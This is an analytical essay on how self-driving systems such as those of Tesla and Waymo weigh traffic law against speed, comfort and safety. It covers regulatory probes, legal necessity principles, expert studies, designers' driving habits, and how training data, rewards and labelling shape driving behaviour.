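In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the maximum-speed setting would not return. He called it an "anti pattern", programmers' term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it solves. The Chinese news report *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (凤凰网, 2026) describes owners who find the Standard profile too fast and others whose cars drive below the limit even in the Mad Max profile. The profiles also change from one software update to the next. In NHTSA's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), an owner writes that the Standard profile often speeds on highways and changes lanes aggressively to pass slower vehicles.

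The driver still pays any speeding ticket. NHTSA stressed that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic law when it asked Tesla about the Mad Max profile in October 2025. Drivers can slow the car by taking over, but they can no longer set in advance how far above the limit it may go. No profile offers quick lane changes at a legal speed. Tesla says it wants the car to match the preferences of the people inside, but a higher speed also raises the risk to people outside, who do not choose the profile.

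A week before Mad Max appeared, NHTSA had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, according to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025). The investigation followed 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that caused 23 injuries. These figures cover Full Self-Driving in general, including cars that ran red lights, so they do not measure the danger of any one profile. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* reports that in June 2026 Sweden urged the European Union not to approve the system across the bloc unless Tesla stops it from exceeding posted limits. This would in effect make the speed limit a hard constraint, instead of one factor the software weighs against others.

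### Speeding past schools

Tesla also runs robotaxis, some without a human monitor in the car, so there may be no driver to hold responsible. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that these cars drive too fast in active school zones. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000, all of them 2026 Cybercabs or Model Ys. The petitioner supplied videos of several incidents. As of 13 October, NHTSA had not decided whether to open a full investigation, and Tesla had not responded to a request for comment.

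Small differences in speed matter a lot near a school. Suppose a child steps out 14.5 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car is going 25 mph, it stops just in time, but if it is going 35 mph, it hits the child at about 27 mph.

Even if the videos show that the cars were speeding, they cannot show why. Tesla's software can misread road signs, so a Tesla that speeds or runs a stop sign may not be breaking the law deliberately. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* argues that, since the cameras can read signs, it must be. But a Belgian safety group found in September 2026 that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits, as Claims Journal also reported. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*, writes that Tesla is building maps to fix problems that include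 speed limits. A robotaxi that speeds past a school may have missed the sign, failed to recognise that the lower limit was in force, or followed a setting that permits speeding. Only the last would be a value choice about speed, although a company also makes a choice if it knows about the errors and keeps the cars near schools.

### Waymo's closed lanes

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls over cars that broke rules in ways no one had intended. Each recall covered the company's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight such incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

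The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before filing the recall, but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes at the end of the month. California had barred its cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country.

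A Waymo car appeared to drive assertively when it tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, briefly driving on the shoulder. California police sometimes use these roadblocks to hold traffic back, weaving a patrol car slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by his first one, but he stayed behind it because the officer clearly did not want him to pass. He concludes that driving is social behaviour as well as a matter of rules.

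A more assertive setting could produce the same manoeuvre, since a planner with a high penalty for lost time will overtake a slow vehicle sooner. But if the software does not recognise that the police have closed the road, even a cautious planner may try to pass. Changing the weight on traffic law would not help, because the software cannot weigh a closure it has not detected. Failures of recognition will also lead a car into danger more often if it overtakes more readily.

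Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. NHTSA is also asking whether an update that Waymo released in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after the update. Even if nobody at Waymo wanted a car to pass a school bus, somebody had to decide how much evidence the company needed that a fix worked before the cars kept driving the same routes.

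### Permission from the duty of care

D'Amato and colleagues allow software to break the traffic code in emergencies because each driver owes a duty of care to everyone else on the road. American courts already recognise a necessity defence for drivers who break a traffic rule to prevent a greater harm. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

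In Florida, the defence requires a real and imminent danger that the driver did not intentionally cause. The driver must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. D'Amato and colleagues turn these conditions into a test for the planner. The car may break a traffic rule only if all of the following hold:

1. Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision.
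2. The car cannot avoid the collision while obeying the rules.
3. The software predicts that obeying would cause greater harm.
4. The manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care to anybody else.

They count any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the planner does not have to compare injuries. The planner must also predict that the car can return to obeying the rules, or reach a safe state, by the end of its planned path.

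Their main example is a pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road in front of a car that cannot stop in time. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the double yellow line to avoid the pedestrian. If swerving would bring the car too close to an approaching vehicle, it must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. The car may not transfer the danger to the people in the other vehicle, because they had no part in the conflict.

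Without an imminent collision, the answer depends on the wording of the law. The car must obey explicit rules, such as a posted speed limit. Where the law calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable" or "when safe to do so", the car should choose the manoeuvre that helps traffic move, provided the risk is reasonable. Some codes let drivers cross into the oncoming lane to get round an obstruction, and the software may treat a double-parked vehicle as one. The table applies these principles to cases from this section:

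| Case | Is a collision imminent? | What the law requires | May the car do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll through an all-way stop | No | A complete stop | No |
| Drive at 70 mph to keep up with traffic | No | No more than 65 mph | No |
| Cross the centre line to pass a double-parked van | No | Keep right except to pass an obstruction | Yes, when reasonably safe |
| Cross a double line to avoid a pedestrian | Yes | Stay in lane | Yes, if this endangers nobody else |

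The second row is the hardest to defend. If everyone else is driving at 70 mph, a car at 65 may make lane changes and rear-end collisions slightly more likely, but that risk is spread over many trips, and no particular collision is imminent. The principles therefore rule out the exception that Google once made for safety. D'Amato and colleagues also count the judgement of the police as part of the legal system that defines a driver's duties. A critic could reply that police who never stop anyone for driving 5 mph over the limit have changed those duties in practice. Still, a company that relied on this argument would be treating police leniency towards individual drivers as permission for a whole fleet.

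### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Passing a slow cyclist on a road with a double line is a harder case, because nobody is in immediate danger and waiting delays everyone behind. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology put this case to 18 experts, out of 35 people invited. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, in fields that included motion planning, safety, psychology, ethics and law.

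Each expert watched a short video in which an automated vehicle, taking a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing, and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty for now. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why. They then sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason that the experts had given earlier in the interviews, such as safety, legal compliance, efficiency and comfort.

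Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several who expected the car to overtake thought the human would take control to do it, usually to save time. Strict compliance has a weakness in a supervised car, because if the software refuses to pass, an impatient driver may take over and overtake the cyclist anyway, possibly in a hurry.

Some experts also said what the car *should* do. Only one, the group's only specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said it should stay behind the cyclist. At least six said it should pass. They argued that waiting would frustrate passengers and other drivers, disrupt traffic and raise emissions, and that a car following close behind could make the cyclist uncomfortable.

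The experts consistently put safety first but disagreed on which action was safer. One motion-planning researcher thought the car would stay back to avoid a risky manoeuvre, while a safety consultant thought holding up traffic created its own risks. They also disagreed about the law. Earlier in the interviews, four had described obeying traffic rules as a moral baseline, whereas the safety consultant wanted cars to depart from the speed limit when keeping to it would increase risk. Yet the same consultant said cars should follow the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it. Suryana and colleagues say another expert, who studies human factors in transport, advocated strict rule-following, but they also list that person among those who wanted the car to pass.

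Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from these answers. Safety always comes first. The car should act pragmatically when strict obedience to traffic rules would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, as long as it fully maintains safety. The car should obey the law by default, but a carefully limited departure may be justified when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

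This is much more permissive than the Stanford and Ford principles, which would keep the car behind the cyclist. The interviews offer only limited support for it, because the main questions were about what the experts expected to happen. Some experts volunteered a view on what the car should do, but counting them doesn't show how many of the experts held that view. The condition that the car must fully maintain safety is also hard to apply, since overtaking always adds some risk. Designers would still need something like the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner.

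The double line is often a proxy for how far ahead the road is clear, which software can measure. At 50 km/h, the car travels 80 metres while it gains 40 on a cyclist riding at 25. An oncoming car at the same speed would cover another 80, so the automated vehicle needs a clear view of at least 160 metres, plus a margin, before it pulls out. An oncoming lane that is "currently empty" may not offer that. Where the view is long enough, the case for passing is good, and lawmakers can write the exception themselves. One of the British experts expected the car to pass because the United Kingdom has such an exception, which lets drivers cross the line to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

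## Do designers' own driving habits pass into the cars they build?

The Delft experts disagreed about whether an automated vehicle should wait behind a cyclist, and ordinary drivers disagree too. Someone who always waits may find it natural for a car to wait, while someone who squeezes past may find the same car timid. If designers set parameters by this kind of instinct, one engineer's driving habits could affect how thousands of cars behave.

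### The Arizona State hypothesis

A team of engineers, psychologists and a theatre scholar at Arizona State University has stated most directly that designers' driving habits may pass into the cars they build. The team built CHARTOPOLIS, a model town where small robot cars drive themselves or are driven by remote control, and a matching computer simulation. In *CHARTOPOLIS*, Ulhas, Ravichander and colleagues (2022) point out that people who all obey the law still drive differently. They leave different gaps, for example, and respond differently when a light changes or a new speed limit begins. Ulhas and colleagues think these differences reflect drivers' motives, values and moral priorities. A programmer has the same freedom within the law and may choose the car's parameters, they write, "possibly reflecting their own driving personality".

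The idea that programmers build their own driving habits into cars is a conjecture, and the paper offers no evidence that any programmer has done it. The paper also mentions an alternative, in which an automated procedure picks the parameters that use the least energy or give the smoothest ride. The team objects to both because nobody spells out the ethical side of the choice in either case.

The word "programmer" could mean either a designer or a coder. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) distinguish the two in *Self-Driving Cars* but admit that the line is not always sharp. If a specification asks only for "a comfortable gap", for example, the coder has to decide how large the gap should be and acts as a designer in making that choice.

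The Arizona team does have unpublished data on drivers. The team reports that people with power-oriented values were more likely to say they drove aggressively, and people with benevolent values were more likely to say they drove considerately. Power-oriented, aggressive drivers also had significantly more traffic violations.

These data probably come from three surveys of more than 1,000 American drivers, which Arizona State University reported to the US Army Research Office in *Developing and Signaling Trust in Synthetic Autonomous Agents (SAAs)* (2019). In two of the surveys, valuing benevolence predicted good driving, while valuing power predicted errors, violations and aggression. The other survey confirmed that people report their traffic citations honestly, which lends the results some support, but the link between values and driving style still rests on what people said about themselves.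 Someone who claims to be kind may also claim to drive kindly. In follow-up studies, people who valued benevolence said they would drive more slowly past children than people who valued power said they would.

The team had submitted the surveys for publication by the end of 2019, yet the 2022 paper still describes the data as unpublished. That paper also announces new studies in which participants would answer questionnaires about their values and then drive both the simulator and a robot car, but the team does not appear to have published them. The project's web page, Arizona State University's *CHARTOPOLIS*, lists only one result, a 2018 thesis on the testbed. The planned studies would not test the claim about programmers anyway, because the participants would be drivers and the team would deliberately build controllers to imitate them.

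*The interplay of personality traits with drivers' gap acceptance* also supports the link between personality and driving. In its online experiment, 121 people watched traffic approach an intersection and judged when they would turn. Sensation seekers accepted smaller gaps, and more agreeable people wanted larger ones. A self-driving car's planning software also needs a number for the gap it will accept.

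Working backwards from a number in the software to somebody's values is much harder. The 2019 report proposes "value-governed parameters", such as a weight representing power that makes a robot car speed up to finish its task, or one representing benevolence that makes it slow down for pedestrians. It suggests that an ambulance might give priority to power. But in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, on which the surveys draw, power means status and control over others. An ambulance driver who hurries to save a patient is acting from benevolence, so a fast car does not show that its designer values power.

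### Setting a number by hand

A designer's driving habits could influence the software when the designer sets a numerical value, chooses which recordings the system learns from, judges a test ride or decides which complaints deserve a response. They could also influence it less visibly if the whole team shares a background that makes one driving style seem normal.

Suppose a designer has to choose how closely a car follows the one ahead, no standard specifies the gap, and the designer starts from what feels normal when driving. The car would reproduce the designer's habits only if people know how they drive, and their knowledge seems patchy.

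Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, gave 62 German drivers a questionnaire that scores six driving styles, including risky, anxious and careful. They then measured how the same people drove a research car, focusing on rural roads. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that only 31 of the 1,080 correlations between the six scores and 180 driving measures were significant at the 1% level. Chance alone would produce about 11, though this comparison is rough because many of the measures overlap.

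The 31 correlations ranged in size from 0.33 to 0.47, so a style score accounted for 11% to 22% of the differences between drivers on those measures. Twenty-two of them involved acceleration or how abruptly it changed. The scores were almost unrelated to where people placed the car in its lane or how they cut curves. The questionnaire covers tendencies and feelings rather than specific behaviour, so people may know their own following gap better than these results suggest.

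The drivers kept on average about 15 cm to the right of the lane's centre, and few followed the centre line through curves. Yet Haselberger and colleagues note that lane-keeping systems mostly keep strictly to the centre. So at least one common setting differs from how most people drive, presumably including the engineers who chose it. They may have chosen the centre because it is the easiest target to define.

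People also have trouble recognising their own driving when a car reproduces it. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), 48.4% of participants correctly identified a replay of their own style, while 79.9% correctly identified a sporty one.

### Judging a test ride

Designers also ride in the car and decide whether its driving feels right. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied a similar judgment with 15 university students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile simulated route. In the second, the students were passengers in four tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning at traffic lights.

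The simulated car performed every task in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's, and the passenger's own. The researchers did not tell the students that one of the styles was their own. They also changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed the steering so that quirks of the simulator would not reveal it.

Basu and colleagues compared driving styles using a defensiveness score that combined measures such as headway, braking distance and turning speed. The students tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, but believed that it drove as they did. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their real style. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of the students failed to pick out their own driving. One student, responding to a recording of their own driving, complained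 that the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

If designers are like these students, an engineer who adjusts the planner until the ride feels right will produce a car that drives more defensively than they do, and will think it drives the way they do. An aggressive driver would not necessarily build an aggressive car, although the engineer's taste as a passenger would still affect how the car drives.

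That conclusion needs support from a larger study. Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own in at least one task, but six never did. The difference in defensiveness was significant in only two of the four tasks, and in another task the average choice was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The main statistical test treats several answers from each student as separate evidence, so it overstates the certainty. The simulator did not move, which may have made speed harder to feel. People who enjoy a ride may also conclude that it resembles their own driving, which could explain the high correlation.

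Other researchers have found the opposite preference. Haselberger and colleagues cite nine studies to support the view that drivers usually want a car that drives as they do. Either way, a designer on a test ride experiences the car only from inside, and feels a hard stop immediately but not how close the car came to a cyclist.

### Sorting complaints

Once passengers start using a car, designers have to decide which complaints call for a change. If passengers report that the car waits too long at roundabouts, a designer who would have gone sooner may be more likely to see a fault than one who would also have waited. Some Tesla owners have complained that its profiles are too fast and others that they are too slow, so no change would satisfy everyone. It is unknown how often a designer's own driving sways such decisions, because the surveys and simulator experiments did not examine this.

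Passengers are also more likely to complain than pedestrians, because they know which company to write to and can describe what happened. A pedestrian who steps back from the kerb because a car approached too fast may never report it. Even a designer with no strong driving habits would therefore hear more about lost time and uncomfortable braking than about frightened pedestrians.

### A shared idea of normal driving

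Some assumptions are so common in a team that nobody notices them. Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who worked on automated vehicles at Nissan, told WardsAuto that "there are no people isolated from their cultural context". She described her work as looking for views of cars that people take for granted. A team probably won't argue about a habit that all its members share, though it may argue about one person's odd habit.

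*What makes a good driver on public roads and race tracks?* (Doubek, Salzmann and de Winter, 2021) is relevant to whether engineers have a distinctive idea of good driving. The researchers interviewed 30 people for about an hour each: ten driving instructors, ten racing and chassis engineers at Porsche, and ten Porsche race drivers. The interviewees described good driving, then commented on videos of town streets, country roads and race tracks.

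The interviewees thought a racing driver should reach the car's limit, but a driver on public roads should stay well below it and drive with smoothness, anticipation, attention and calm, without aggression. Doubek and colleagues judged the three groups' answers similar enough to present together, without analyzing each group separately. On this evidence, engineers do not have a professional ideal of their own, even though the Porsche engineers rated their racing experience at 3.7 out of 5 on average.

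These engineers worked on racing cars and chassis, not automated driving, and the interviews recorded their ideals, which may differ from how they drive. Designers who share ideals could also still set most parameters differently. For example, two designers who both want "anticipation" could choose a headway of 1.4 or 2.8 seconds, and the car could be smooth and attentive with either.

All ten engineers in the sample were men. In the German road study, men used more of the car's capacity to accelerate than women did, and they cut into curves early about 5% of the time, versus 2% for women. A mostly male team might therefore regard slightly brisker driving as normal. But ten engineers from one sports-car maker don't reliably represent the people who design automated vehicles, and individual drivers differed greatly.

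### Answering as a driver or as an expert

People may also set their own habits aside when they decide for a machine. *Autonomous Vehicles Enabled by the Integration of IoT, Edge Intelligence, 5G*, a technical review, describes an experiment that compared people who programmed an automated vehicle for a dilemma with people who drove through it in a simulator. The programmers were more willing to endanger the car's occupants instead of pedestrians. If the same shift occurs in ordinary traffic, a pushy driver could sincerely program a car to drive considerately.

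The largest set of interviews with experts also concerns crash dilemmas. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people: 33 with direct experience developing automated vehicles, ten who had worked more generally on AI or automation, and three regulators. In one scenario, the car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement.

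The interviewers then varied details, such as the number of people or who was on the wrong side of the road, to see whether the experts would change their minds. Thirteen kept their opinions in both scenarios, 16 changed them in one or both, 11 wavered without settling on a new view, and six avoided the question. Opinions that shift this easily in an hour's conversation are weak evidence of what someone would write into software.

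Seventeen experts cited saving more lives, ten cited obeying the rules of the road, and ten cited who was responsible for the danger. Five thought the victims' character mattered, and three insisted on always protecting the occupant. Some gave more than one reason.

One of those three experts came close to the Arizona hypothesis by using their own imagined driving as the standard for a car. The expert said that, as a driver, they would avoid the boulder out of "self-preservation and that's all", and that society should accept from software what it accepts from a human driver. This is a single case, but the interviewers did not ask anyone how they drove, so others may have reasoned the same way without saying so.

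Other answers concerned the employer's influence. One expert considered how a decision would look from "a company PR perspective", and another had heard from several companies that the people in the vehicle must survive.

### Inside Nissan's laboratory

Researchers have to observe engineers at work to see what they put into a car, because interviews reveal only their opinions. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, 2016) gives an insiders' account of a Nissan research laboratory in Silicon Valley. Nissan had hired social scientists to help its cars fit in with city traffic. They filmed intersections, interviewed road users and travelled with them, while the engineers had to specify in advance how the car should act.

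The engineers readily took up an observation about four-way stops. Cars are supposed to cross in the order they arrive, but drivers sometimes "piggyback" on another car's turn. Suppose a blue car is next in line, but a red car crossing in front blocks its way. A yellow car that arrived after the blue one can cross at that moment. This breaks the rule, but other drivers accept it, and it keeps traffic moving.

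The social scientists Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin believe the engineers liked piggybacking because it was relatively easy to program. The software already tracked the order of arrival and could tell whether a path was clear. The engineers were less receptive to other observations. In one recording, two women step into the road, stop and point, and the waiting driver sees that they are working out where to go. To reach the same conclusion, the software would have to recognise that the women are together. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin write in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers tended to set such observations aside as "compelling yet rather irrelevant" unless somebody turned them into diagrams of a road user's possible states, such as waiting and crossing.

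In this account, ease of coding influenced the choice of driving behaviours more than anyone's driving style did. This had ethical effects, because a practice that saves drivers time was easier to program than the small negotiations that protect pedestrians. The laboratory did consider pedestrians, and its work led to a light strip on a Nissan concept car that signals the car's intentions. But the engineers did not initially consider how other people would interpret the car's movements when they designed them.

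The social scientists studied road users and did not record how their engineering colleagues drove. An engineer might have welcomed the idea because they piggybacked every morning, but the account could not show this. The account also describes early research, well before any of this software would go into production.

### What could filter a habit out

A parameter usually passes through many hands before release. Suppose each of $n$ designers would choose a headway that differs from the public's average by $b$, a preference that all designers share, plus a personal deviation. If the personal deviations are independent with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the team averages everyone's choice, the result will differ from the public's average by

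$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where the second term is the typical size of the personal part that remains. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for $\sigma$ and nine designers, that part shrinks to 0.17 seconds, or 5 metres at 30 m/s. If designers as a group prefer headways 0.3 seconds shorter than the public does, the resulting 9 metres remain however large the team is. The averaging also disappears if one senior engineer makes the decision.

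Standards rule out some extreme choices. The UN rule for automated lane keeping sets a minimum headway of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, so a designer's habitual headway of 1.2 seconds would not be allowed, but 2 or 3 seconds would. Borenstein and colleagues warn against treating compliance as proof of a good design. Their example is the Ford Pinto of the 1970s, which met the rear-end collision standards of its time even though the position of its fuel tank endangered people. Professional codes require engineers to put public safety first, but Borenstein and colleagues find that these codes offer little specific guidance on self-driving cars.

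Simulation can expose a bad habit by testing a setting in thousands of situations, but someone still has to choose the situations and decide what counts as a good result. If they score passengers' comfort but not cyclists' unease, the simulation may replace one engineer's preference with a consistent preference for passengers.

The law can force a company to remove a behaviour after release, as it did with Tesla's rolling stop. That feature looks like a human habit copied into software, but rolling through stop signs is too common to be evidence of how its designers drive. Fear of liability affects the software before release, because it leads companies to favour behaviour they can defend in court. This may make a car drive more carefully, but it may also lead companies to favour crashes for which someone else is to blame.

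Commercial pressure tends to favour the customer. Milford and colleagues recall that Mercedes-Benz drew heavy public criticism for saying it would put the safety of its cars' occupants ahead of that of other road users. They presume the motive was commercial, since a car that might sacrifice its buyer would be hard to sell. Public criticism counters this pressure, but mostly on subjects dramatic enough to reach the news.

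These filters make it unlikely that a car will drive just like any one of its designers. They replace personal priorities with organisational ones, and they work best on settings that somebody checks. A personal habit is more likely to survive in a setting that no rule fixes and no customer notices, such as ten centimetres of clearance beside a cyclist. Borenstein and colleagues endorse a rule that those who design, develop or deploy a computing system share moral responsibility for its foreseeable effects, so they would not excuse the designers on the grounds that many people were involved.

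### A study that would settle the matter

None of these studies compares engineers' measured driving with the parameters they chose. Such a comparison would require people who set parameters for a living and a comparison group of ordinary drivers. Researchers would record all participants driving their own cars for a few weeks, measuring headway, braking, speed and distance from cyclists when passing. Participants would also describe their driving and, as in the experiment by Basu and colleagues, choose the style they prefer as passengers.

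Each participant would then tune the same planner for the same traffic scenes. A random half would enter numbers directly, and the other half would adjust the car after simulated rides. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between measured and chosen headways, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 85 designers. About 30 would be enough if the correlation were 0.5. The pattern of results would separate several explanations:

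| What the chosen settings match | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Designers' measured driving, even after allowing for their self-descriptions and passenger preferences | Habits pass into the software |
| Designers' descriptions of their driving, but not their measured driving | Designers build the driver they believe they are |
| Only the style they prefer as passengers | Taste in being driven matters more than driving habits |
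| None of these, but designers as a group differ from other drivers | A shared professional background influences the settings |

A laboratory result would not show whether the habit remains in the software at release. To find out, researchers could use a company's software records, which show who changed a parameter and when. When a new engineer takes over the settings for lane changes, the researchers could check whether the settings drift towards that engineer's own driving and whether reviewers reverse the drift. They would have to measure the engineer's driving before the job began, because months of work on a cautious car might change it.

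Companies may hesitate to share confidential parameters and data on their employees' driving. The open-source program openpilot would be an easier place to start, since anyone can read its settings and the history of changes to them. Its contributors would only have to agree to record how they drive.

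## Whose driving does a trained system copy, and whose is it measured against?

Many newer driving systems have no readable settings like openpilot's. Their developers train a neural network on recorded driving, and the gap it keeps to the car ahead results from millions of internal numbers, none of which stands for a gap. People still influence the driving by choosing and labeling the recordings and deciding what to reward. They also choose which human driver the finished car has to match.

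### Learning from recordings

Imitation learning trains a driving system to reproduce recorded human driving. For each recorded moment $i$, the developers have what the cameras saw, $x_i$, and the path the driver then took, $y_i$. The network $f$ proposes a path from the same images, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, $\theta$, to reduce the average squared distance between the two paths over all $N$ moments:

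$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\right\rVert^2$$

The formula has no term for safety, the law or following distance. The network in the research system *ReWAM* (2026), for example, takes four frames from the front camera and the current positions of nearby road users, and outputs eight future positions for the car, half a second apart. To find out what following distance it keeps, someone has to put it behind other cars many times and measure. If the distance is too short, the developers have no setting for it that they can raise, so they must change the training or add a rule that overrides the network.

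A network trained with this formula averages its drivers' behaviour. Suppose that in otherwise identical scenes, 70 drivers keep a headway of 1 second and 30 keep 3 seconds. The squared distance is smallest at the average, so the network learns 1.6 seconds, a gap that none of them left. If the developers discard half the clips of the close followers, it learns 1.9 seconds. At 30 m/s, that adds about 10 metres to the gap, although nobody has chosen a following distance. Many networks avoid this averaging by predicting several possible paths with a probability for each, but then somebody has to decide how the car picks among them.

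Tesla gets its training footage from owners who agree to share it and from its own test drivers, according to *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024), a summary of reporting by Business Insider. Tesla owners don't represent all road users, and cyclists contribute no driving to the footage.

Ordinary driving recordings contain few emergencies, so a network trained on them has little to copy when one occurs. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tested ADAPT, a leading model trained on human driving, in a scenario where an oncoming car suddenly crosses into the lane. ADAPT reproduced people's reactions poorly. The researchers think the likely reasons are that its training goal was too simple and its data included too few critical situations.

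Adding crashes to the training data has a drawback too, because it can increase false alarms. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) compares three world models, networks that generate possible futures for a traffic scene. Half a second before real collisions, two of them generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of their futures, while the third, which had learned to generate collisions, did so in 86%. On uneventful clips from the same collection of accident footage, the third model generated false collisions in 8% of futures, compared with 2% for the others. On a separate set of routine driving, none of the three exceeded 1%. This is a good trade-off on the test clips, but in real traffic uneventful moments vastly outnumber the half-seconds before a crash. Even a 1% rate could therefore mean many false alarms, and a designer again has to weigh missed collisions against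 needless braking.

### Rewards, preferences and rules on top

After imitation training, developers often train the network further by reinforcement learning. The network drives in simulation, receives a score, or reward, for each attempt, and is adjusted to favour behaviour that scored well. The reward is a cost function with the sign reversed. The weights in the reward express the same priorities as those in a planner's cost function, but they are used during training and are not settings in the finished car.

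A reward can also come from people's preferences. Raters watch two drives, A and B, and pick the better one. A second network then learns a reward $r$ for each drive that predicts their choices, commonly by this formula:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 75% of raters prefer a car that waits behind a cyclist to one that squeezes past, a logistic reward model fitted to their choices will score waiting about 1.1 higher than passing. The raters' judgement then replaces a number the designer would have set, but the designer still selects the raters and decides what they see. Raters who watch from the passenger seat would favour comfort for the same reason as designers on a test ride.

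The scores that researchers use to compare systems reflect similar priorities. *ReWAM*'s developers tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, with 12,146 scenarios in the test set. Its main score combines five measures: no at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable road, time to collision, comfort and progress. Comfort and progress benefit the people inside the car. Time to collision helps protect people outside, but only if the car is on course to hit them, so a car could pass 30 centimetres from a cyclist without losing marks on that measure. The first measure counts only collisions for which the car is at fault, so it doesn't address the problem Koopman raised of a robotaxi that others keep hitting from behind.

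Developers can also add fixed rules on top of a network, such as RSS's minimum following distance. Such a rule sets only a lower limit. If it requires a gap of 1.4 seconds and the network has learned 1 second, the car keeps 1.4. If the network has learned 3 seconds from recordings of cautious drivers, the rule has no effect and the car keeps 3.

### What Tesla's labellers described

People also make choices when they label training data. Labellers mark lane lines, kerbs and signs in video clips, and the network learns to recognise what they mark. In 2024, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla employees who did this work for Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, at sites in Buffalo, Palo Alto and Draper, Utah. They reviewed 30-second clips for about $20 an hour.

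Seven of them said Tesla sometimes seemed relaxed about traffic rules, according to an extract in Quartz. Some said they had been told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey them. One former worker called this "a driver-first mentality" and thought the aim was a car that drives like a human. The phrase is accurate about who benefits, since a driver who turns on red against the sign saves perhaps a minute, while the added risk falls mainly on people in the crossing and on traffic with a green light.

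The pace of the work may also have mattered. One batch of clips could come from several countries, each with its own rules, while software tracked how long a worker stayed active in the labelling program. An anonymous labeller who joined in 2022 wrote in a companion essay that leaving the program to look up a traffic law could trigger an alert and a disciplinary meeting. If that is right, the company made it risky for labellers to check the law. The labeller also wrote that managers sometimes listened to objections about the signs and sometimes told workers to mind their own business. Tesla had not responded to the essay's claims when Driving.co.uk summarised it in *Tesla insider says working for Elon Musk's Autopilot-training team is like being …*.

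These accounts are fairly good evidence that some labellers received such instructions, although they are not independent of each other, since one outlet gathered them all and the essayist may be among the 17. They are much weaker evidence about how the cars drove, because another team may have labelled the same signs, Tesla may have left those clips out of training, or the car may have taken the rule from a map. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* also points out that the system has other safeguards, such as yielding to oncoming traffic. To find out how the cars drove, somebody would have to test the same software versions repeatedly at junctions with these signs. Tesla's rolling stop makes the accounts easier to believe, because the company released to its customers a feature that deliberately broke a traffic rule.

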